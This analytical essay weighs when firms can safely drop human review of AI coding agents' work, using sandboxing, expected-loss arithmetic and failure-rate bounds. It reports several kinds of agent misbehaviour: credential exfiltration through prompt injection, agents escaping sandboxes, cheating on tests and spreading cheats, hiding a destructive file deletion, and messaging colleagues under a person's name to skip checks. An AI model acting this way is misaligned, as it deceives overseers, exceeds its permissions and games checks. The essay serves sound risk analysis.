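Limits on file and network access can contain the damage when a model follows an injected instruction, but a firm needs both. An agent that can read the developer's login keys and contact any server can send the keys to an attacker. If the firm limits only file access, the agent can still send out whatever is in the project. If it limits only network access, the agent may be able to alter system files to give itself wider network access later. In one of Anthropic's internal exercises, Claude followed a malicious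 instruction to send out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing connections would have stopped the theft, because the instruction had seemed to come from the user.

### The three production cases

The table shows how the six limits apply to the cases at Replit, AWS and PocketOS, assuming the published accounts are right, including the anonymous claim that Kiro deleted and recreated the environment.

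| Limit | Replit | AWS and Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| File isolation | No effect | No effect | Prevented, if it hid the file with the token |
| Network allow-list | Prevented, if it left out the live database | No effect, since the task needed access | Prevented, if it left out Railway |
| Narrow credentials | Prevented | Probably prevented | Prevented |
| Test separate from production | Prevented | Little effect, since the engineers wanted to change a live system | Prevented, if each had its own credentials |
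| Approval of deletions | Prevented, if someone read the request | Prevented, if someone read the request | Prevented, if someone read the request |
| Backups out of reach | Loss reduced | Little effect, since customers lost service and not data | Loss reduced |

Limiting credentials would have helped most because all three agents could do more than their tasks required. File isolation would have helped only at PocketOS, and only if it was stricter than Claude Code's default sandbox, which would have let the agent's commands read the token. The network limit might not have been practical at PocketOS, since an agent working on a test system hosted by Railway would have needed to contact Railway.

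The right limit is easy to choose after a loss. PocketOS believed its token was a narrow credential, so a policy of using narrow credentials might not have prevented the loss. Someone would have had to test what the token could do.

### Whether a sandbox removes the need for trust

If a sandbox keeps an agent from doing any damage, the firm doesn't have to trust the agent, but it still has to trust the sandbox and whoever configured it. For example, an engineer might exempt one command from the sandbox to get a release out and forget to remove the exemption.

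This is still an improvement, because a firm can check a sandbox more easily than it can check an agent. An engineer can have the agent try to write to a forbidden folder and see whether the attempt fails, and the result should stay the same if the model changes. Security specialists have also spent years attacking the operating-system features that many sandboxes use. Anthropic reports that these established components have been dependable in its products, and that the software it wrote itself was weaker.

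Isolation can also make an agent harder to watch. Anthropic's corporate customers found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine where Cowork ran. Administrators can retrieve records afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Agents at leading AI labs have escaped test environments and broken into other companies' systems. In a separate incident, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company has since removed live internet access from its most advanced training and added a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports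 that OpenAI also monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, because an incident in July showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

The European Union's AI Office has been looking into OpenAI and Anthropic since the break-ins. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's AI Act applied, with some arguing that its research exemption covers this kind of testing. By 6 December, the European Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies could face fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales.

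These failures involved labs that were testing some of the most capable models in existence, so we can't infer from them how often a sandbox fails when an ordinary firm's agent fixes tax bugs. But the labs had expert staff and a strong interest in containment, and their sandboxes still failed. A firm with a smaller security team should assume that its own sandbox may fail too, and keep its most valuable credentials and backups somewhere else.

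A sandbox also can't fully protect a system that the agent is supposed to change. Suppose the shop asks its agent to refund everyone who paid tax on a gift card. The agent needs permission to change past orders and send money. A sandbox can keep it away from the payroll, but can't block incorrect refunds while allowing correct ones. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, something it would have refused to do a year earlier. The work apparently became valuable enough to justify the risk.

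A firm can make an agent's changes to live data safer without denying it access. For example, an agent processing refunds for a shop can first rehearse them on a copy of the orders, and an engineer can compare the totals before and after. The agent can then process a hundred real orders at a time, saving the old values so that the shop can restore them. For code, OpenAI recommends frequent small commits, which let a developer undo one step without losing the rest.

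Releasing a change gradually limits the damage from mistakes that the rehearsal missed. Suppose the shop takes 1,000 gift-card orders an hour, and the agent's new code for calculating tax overcharges every one of them. If the shop gives the new version to everyone and notices the problem after three hours, 3,000 customers will have paid too much. If only 1% of customers get it at first, about 30 will have overpaid in that time. The shop may take longer to notice because fewer customers will complain, but even after 30 hours only about 300 will have overpaid.

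These methods work best for changes that a firm can divide up and undo. The shop can restore an old order record, but it may not get back a refund sent to the wrong person, and it can't test the deletion of a storage volume by deleting 1% of it first. A copy may also behave differently from the live system, especially if the live system depends on a bank or another outside service. Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even in auto mode.

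## When a firm can drop the human check

Even after a firm has limited the damage an agent can do, it must decide which of the agent's changes a person should check. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on how Google keeps its services running, says that human review cannot keep up with the volume of machine-written code. A firm can sensibly drop a check that costs more than the losses it prevents. It can often show that this is true of checks on routine changes, but it will rarely have enough evidence to show it for the most damaging actions.

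### What a check is worth

Suppose a change has a chance p of causing a failure, and the failure would cost the firm L. A reviewer catches a share d of such failures in advance, and each check costs c. On average, the check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

The figures in this table are only illustrative.

| Change | p | L | d | Loss prevented per check | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
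| Routine change | 0.5% | $20,000 | 60% | $60 | $50 |
| Routine change by a better agent | 0.1% | $20,000 | 60% | $12 | $50 |
| Database deletion | 0.01% | $5 million | 60% | $300 | $50 |

The deletion goes wrong far less often than the routine change, but checking it is worth five times as much. As models improve, checking routine changes will therefore stop being worth the cost before checking deletions does. If a new model cut every failure rate to a fifth, the check on the routine change would prevent only $12 of losses, while the check on the deletion would still prevent $60. The firm would save money by letting deletions through unchecked only if their failure rate fell below one in 60,000.

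The formula has no term for who made the change, so authorship matters only if it affects one of the four quantities. In the 2025 data, for example, agents' changes needed fixes somewhat more often.

The value of d is easy to overestimate. If an automated check already runs, a human check helps only when the person catches a failure that the automated check misses. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, this happened in six out of 1,053 cases, or about 0.6%. With d at 0.6%, a human check on the database deletion would prevent only about $3 of losses. But someone who sees two deletion requests a month would presumably read them more carefully than a tester who has just clicked through fifty prompts.

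The calculation also treats a large loss as simply a multiple of a small one. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $5 million should be willing to pay more than $300 to have someone review the deletion first.

### How much a clean record proves

A firm has to estimate an agent's failure rate from experience, and ruling out rare failures takes many runs. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, meaning that if the true rate were higher, the chance of n runs without a failure would be less than 5%.

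A firm needs 600 clean runs to bring the bound down to 0.5%, 3,000 for 0.1%, and 30,000 for 0.01%. If one run fails, reaching 0.01% takes about 47,000 runs.

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* is a rare published account of a firm dropping human review. Vercel hosts websites and sells AI tools, so the account also advertises its products. An AI model sorts each pull request into high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure are high risk and need a person's approval. Changes to styling, documentation or tests are usually low risk, and an agent can approve them. The company first ran the model silently, then showed engineers its labels, then let it approve changes. Vercel decided in advance to stop if engineers had to revert changes more than three times as often as usual.

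Of 671 low-risk changes at Vercel that skipped human review, engineers reverted none. The 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the revert rate at 0.45%, and Vercel's slightly more cautious method puts it at 0.6%. That is easily low enough for changing the colour of a button but nowhere near low enough for deleting databases, which Vercel doesn't allow without human review. Lowering the 3/n bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 unreviewed changes with no reverts, or about two and a half years at Vercel's volume of a little over 400 pull requests a week, 58% of them unreviewed.

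Vercel also reports that engineers reverted two of 513 low-risk changes that people did review, and concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference. The comparison is weak because engineers could request a review and may have done so for the changes that worried them. Counting reverts also misses bugs that nobody noticed and bugs that someone fixed with a new change.

The most interesting result may be that reviewers raised a security concern on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%, as their workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. The warning label may have prompted some of these concerns, but dropping checks on trivial changes still seems likely to raise d for the important ones.

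### New versions and shared faults

A clean record applies to the version of the model that produced it, and a firm would probably change models several times over two and a half years. The old record still has some value, because a new version is usually better on average. But the new version may fail on tasks that the old one handled well, and an average doesn't show which ones. The firm can rerun a few hundred of its own past tasks in a day or two, which would reveal a failure rate of several percent but not one of one in 10,000. For actions that could do serious damage, it makes sense to bring back the human check after each major update until the new version has built up some record of its own.

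The 3/n rule also assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one model share its faults. Suppose a software company has agents update the online shops of 1,000 customers, and each update has a 0.1% chance of breaking the shop. If the failures are independent, one shop breaks on average. If they all come from a single fault in the model, there is a 99.9% chance that no shop breaks and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of broken shops is the same, but the company could survive losing one customer much more easily than losing them all.

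Shared faults make a long record less informative too. In the extreme case, 1,000 successful updates are no more evidence than one. METR's finding that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others suggests that agents are often closer to this case than to independence. If a firm has 30,000 clean runs across 300 kinds of task, its upper bound on the failure rate for a kind it has not tried may be nearer to 1% than to 0.01%. People share faults as well, since they learn from the same textbooks and copy each other's code, but a thousand developers would rarely all misread their requests in the same way at the same time.

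Cheating can also spread between agents that see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models to study reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the earlier cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

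A team that lets its agents read one another's past changes should reject a cheat and also delete it from the shared record. It should not count 256 connected agents as 256 separate pieces of evidence.

### Whether colleagues meet this standard

No human colleague has ever shown a failure rate below 0.01% in this way. Developers at Vercel each submit 3.8 pull requests a week, so one of them would need about 150 years to complete 30,000. Firms give engineers access to live systems based on much less evidence.

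Some of the reasons for trusting engineers more than agents are good. Engineers have worked on live databases for decades, so a firm knows roughly how often people in general make serious mistakes, whereas each new model has a short history. A person also makes fewer changes. An engineer who makes 200 changes a year and causes a failure in one of every 1,000 will cause one about every five years. A group of agents with the same failure rate that makes 20,000 changes a year will cause 20 a year. The firm gets a hundred times as much work done, but it still has to deal with 20 failures. Engineers are also accountable for what they do.

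Other reasons are weaker. Many human checks do very little, and firms have tolerated this for years. Before its experiment, Vercel found that reviewers approved over half of all pull requests without a comment, and 18% within five minutes. During the experiment, the only rollback linked to an incident followed a change that the classifier had marked high risk and a person had approved.

It would be fairer to base the human check on the action than on whether a person or an agent performs it. AWS normally requires a second person to approve changes to production, which means it doesn't fully trust its engineers with them either. If a firm would let a new employee correct a spelling mistake on the website without review, it has little reason to stop an agent with a good record from doing the same. If it lets an engineer delete the customer database alone, it lacks a check that it needs for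 people as well as agents.

### When passing tests means little

Tests are the most obvious substitute for human reading, since they cost little to run and don't get tired. But a passing test is weak evidence if the agent tends to cheat. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

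In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A test that only measured free space would have passed.

The table combines Gray Swan's figures with figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

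| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the small differences near the top may come from a handful of runs, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to explain that way. If every cheat passed the tests, a team merging 100 passing changes a week would accept about one cheat a week from GPT-6.2 Astra and more than 60 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates are probably lower in everyday work, because a test of cheating needs tasks where cheating is possible, and a job like a one-line tax fix offers few opportunities. Still, a passing test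 result can be much weaker evidence from one model than from another, and a team that switches to a cheaper model may not realise how much evidence it has lost.

Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks and examined 1,518 attempts individually. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the warnings. Because these tasks involve breaking into systems, they may encourage more rule-breaking than a task like fixing a shop's checkout.

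Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is no better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

A firm can make its tests harder to game by keeping some of them where the agent can't read or edit them. It can also plant a shortcut to see whether the agent cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds cheats into coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent has used one, because both people and AI judges can miss cheating. The online shop could leave the expected tax totals in a file that the agent has no reason to open, and check whether the agent opens it.

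### Other substitutes for reading the code

**Review by another model** is already common. At Cloudflare, which provides security and network services for websites, up to seven specialised AI reviewers check each change for problems such as security flaws or slow code. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings and judges how serious the rest are. The system can block a merge and has handled tens of thousands of changes.

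Adding reviewers helps less if they share the agent's blind spots. Suppose an agent misreads 1% of its tasks and an AI reviewer catches 90% of the misreadings, leaving 0.1% of tasks with an uncaught misreading. If the reviewer would misread half of the misread tasks in the same way, and catches 90% of the rest, about 0.55% get through. A second identical reviewer only lowers this to about 0.5%. Using a model from a different company, or giving the reviewer the customer's original complaint instead of the agent's summary of it, would probably help more.

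Salesforce, which sells business software, has built a process aimed at misread requirements. Pandey, in *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, describes it as a series of gates:

1. Before writing code, an agent writes a specification that lists the required behaviour, its assumptions and any open questions.
2. Agents look up whatever the codebase can answer, such as whether a function already exists. A person answers questions that need judgment.
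3. The agent writes a plan and cites evidence from the codebase for each step. A separate agent looks for imagined files and missing tests.
4. The success criteria become tests. These must fail before the agent writes the code and pass afterwards, and a table links each requirement to the code and test that cover it.
5. Several agents review the result independently and then challenge each other's findings. An AI judge can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass.

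The process directs human attention to questions the agents can't settle themselves. In one trial, the agents were adding a control that disconnects part of an app from its data. They asked a person only whether disconnecting should erase the whole value or keep any fixed text in it, which they could not have found out by searching. But Pandey's evidence is limited to two pieces of work, and the second needed no human input. The approach also depends on an agent recognising that it faces a judgment call, and an agent that has never heard of promotional gift cards won't list them as an open question.

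A **formal proof** can establish that code meets a written specification for every possible input, not just the particular cases a test tries, and a computer can check the proof. The shop could prove that its code never adds tax to a gift card or removes tax from a pair of shoes, whatever else is in the basket. Where a proof applies, it does not matter how trustworthy its author is, so proof is an attractive answer to shared faults and cheating.

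A proof that code meets its specification covers only what the specification contains. If a shop's accountants want promotional cards taxed and nobody wrote that down, the shop can prove that its code meets the specification and still fail to tax them. Someone still has to read the specification, though it may be much shorter than the code. Outside services are also hard to cover, because the shop can't prove how its bank will respond to a refund. Proof suits a tax function or an access rule better than a page layout, which nobody can specify exactly.

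**Gradual release** mostly reduces L. It can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test, such as a checkout that crashes. But if the checkout stores slightly wrong totals, the new version may reach everyone before anyone notices.

### How Roblox deploys without a person

Roblox, a gaming platform with 150 million monthly users, lets some changes go live without any human intervention. In the conference talk *Prompt to Prod*, Swerdlow describes how his teams there did this. They started with home page experiments, which can be shown to a small group of users first. Setting up an experiment used to involve 18 steps that needed a person, and agents could not operate many of the tools involved.

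Roblox put security first by building its own sandboxes, giving agents access only when a task needed it, and avoiding long-lived passwords. It also made sure its records showed whether an agent or a person had taken each action. Swerdlow explains why this matters with an example from a friend at a leading AI lab, who left an agent working overnight. The agent messaged his colleagues under his name, asked them to merge its code, and told them they could skip the checks.

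Much of the remaining work had little to do with AI. The teams found they lacked good tests, test deployments and automatic rollback for these changes, so they added them. Firms have known for decades that they should have these safeguards, and a company that already has them will find it easier to drop the human check.

Roblox also had to find a substitute for its reviewers' knowledge. It collected comments from about 700,000 pull requests over three years and grouped similar comments into candidate rules. According to Roblox (2026), experts then edit these rules and decide which to keep, and an agent checks new changes against the approved rules. Developers came to accept nearly 70% of the AI reviewer's suggestions, compared with 55% of those from human reviewers. Swerdlow used these figures to persuade the compliance staff, who had at first refused to let an AI review replace a human one.

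Acceptance rates are a poor measure of safety. A developer may accept ten suggestions about variable names from a reviewer that missed the one serious bug. The number of planted bugs that AI and human reviewers each catch would be a more useful measure.

Swerdlow described the unattended changes as "a small subset of our production changes", mainly on the home page, with eight or nine other kinds of work on the way. Roblox tries out new models before adopting them, for instance by measuring how much untested code each can cover with good tests. It also uses a model to pick low-risk changes for automatic merging, though Swerdlow admits its risk assessments are sometimes wrong.

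The median number of features per engineer rose by 22% in about six months. That figure covers the whole company, so unattended deployment can account for only part of the rise. When an audience member asked whether the new process had caused problems or lost data, Swerdlow talked about safeguards and gave no number of incidents. The talk is good evidence that a large company can deploy some changes unattended, but it doesn't show how safely Roblox does so.

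Other firms may keep human review for reasons the calculation leaves out. Moritz Plassnig runs CloudBees, which sells tools to firms that want to release software faster. He says large firms make developers review every line because of regulations and internal policies, not technical need (Gayton, 2026, *How agentic coding strains enterprise software delivery*). Vercel argues that compliance rules generally require a consistent, documented way of approving changes, which need not involve a second person. That may be true of the standards Vercel follows, but nuclear software at Idaho National Laboratory is an obvious exception.

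### Where Claude falls short when systems fail

A firm that deploys code without a human check may also want an agent to repair whatever breaks. Anthropic's experience suggests that agents are much better at finding evidence about a failure than at deciding what caused it. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), a March talk by an engineer who keeps Anthropic's services running, gives examples of both.

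On New Year's Eve, one of the company's models began returning errors. Claude searched the records, found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images, and traced them to about 200 accounts. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them still unused, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug and not alerted the team that deals with abuse.

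Claude has misdiagnosed another recurring problem. Anthropic's servers store intermediate results so that they don't have to process a whole conversation again for every new word. When a server loses these results, it has to redo the work, and the graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. Each time, Claude concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A note in its instructions fixed this mistake, but he expects it to confuse correlation with cause in other situations. He concludes that "we can't trust LLMs for incident response". Claude's written incident reports also tend to settle on a single cause and leave out history that nobody wrote down.

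Models have improved since March, and Anthropic now relies on Claude more. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude responds first when the company's automated builds and tests fail. One evening, an engineer heard that about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. But a broken test run does the company much less harm than a broken service, so one would expect firms to drop the human check on this kind of work first.

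A wrong diagnosis is also less dangerous if the first remedy is easy to undo. When Claude identifies a recent change as the likely cause, Palcuie recommends rolling it back, if that is easy, and seeing whether the errors stop. An agent could do this unattended with little risk. But an agent that kept adding servers to fix a lost cache could run up a large bill without fixing the fault.

### Calibration or complacency

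Developers also drop checks informally, without working out how much harm a failure could do. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Simon Willison (2026), a software engineer with 25 years' experience, says he no longer reads every line his agents write, even for production systems. He used to think that reading every line separated responsible work from "vibe coding", in which people don't look at the code at all. He now expects Claude Code to get a simple database query right, along with its tests and documentation.

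Willison compares this to working in a large company. If another team provides a service that resizes images, he reads the documentation and uses the service, and looks at the code only if something goes wrong. The comparison makes him uneasy because Claude Code, unlike a team, has no professional reputation to protect. He also worries about the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a departure from the rules as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

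A developer who skips checks on an agent's work could be well calibrated or complacent, depending on the task. Suppose he has seen an agent write 300 simple queries correctly, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 1%. If a faulty query would cost $2,000, a check that catches 60% of faults prevents at most $12 in expected losses per query, and he is right to skip it. If the query handles customers' passwords and a fault could cost $1 million, the same check could prevent up to $6,000 in expected losses, so he would be foolish to skip it even though he has never seen the agent make a mistake.

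If people were calibrating their trust, they would check more carefully when the stakes were higher and after the model changed. The evidence that they do is mixed. Vercel's system is designed to check more carefully when the stakes are higher. But the engineers whom Bappy and colleagues watched trusted their tool about as much with security-critical code as with boilerplate, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. The drop in refusals can't reflect a better estimate of p, since the commands were no safer at the end. It seems that firms can drop checks sensibly when they set rules in advance, while individuals who gradually stop looking often become complacent.

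A clean record is also meaningless if nobody would notice a failure. An agent's code may contain a security hole for a year before an attacker finds it, and the record looks perfect until then. A firm can guard against this by having someone read a random sample of the changes that would otherwise skip review. If each check costs $50, reading one in twenty adds an average of $2.50 per change.

A less visible risk of dropping checks is that engineers may stop understanding their own systems. Swerdlow expects that most engineers will not understand most of the code they are responsible for. He thinks AI can take over the search for bugs in code review, but admits that sharing knowledge "is going to be a problem". Palcuie worries that experienced engineers will lose their skills and that newer ones won't get to practise on easy incidents before a hard one arrives. Osmani's feature that he couldn't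 explain is a small example of this loss of understanding.

These are the views of people who work closely with agents, and nobody in these accounts measured a loss of skill. Palcuie also gives an example that points the other way. A colleague who had been on his team for two or three months used Claude to find the cause of a crash before Palcuie had read two pages of logs. Agents may let newcomers contribute sooner while teaching them less about why the system behaves as it does.

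If the worry is right, dropping checks makes later failures more expensive. Suppose an outage costs $10,000 an hour and engineers who know the code can fix it in two hours, which gives the $20,000 loss used above. At a failure rate of 0.2%, a check prevents $24 of losses and isn't worth $50. If the engineers no longer know the code and need five hours, the loss rises to $50,000 and the check would prevent $60. So a firm could be right to drop any one check and still end up worse off after dropping hundreds of them. Going back to reading every change would be an expensive way to restore that knowledge. It would probably be cheaper to have engineers diagnose an occasional minor incident themselves before they ask the agent, even if the incident lasts a little longer.
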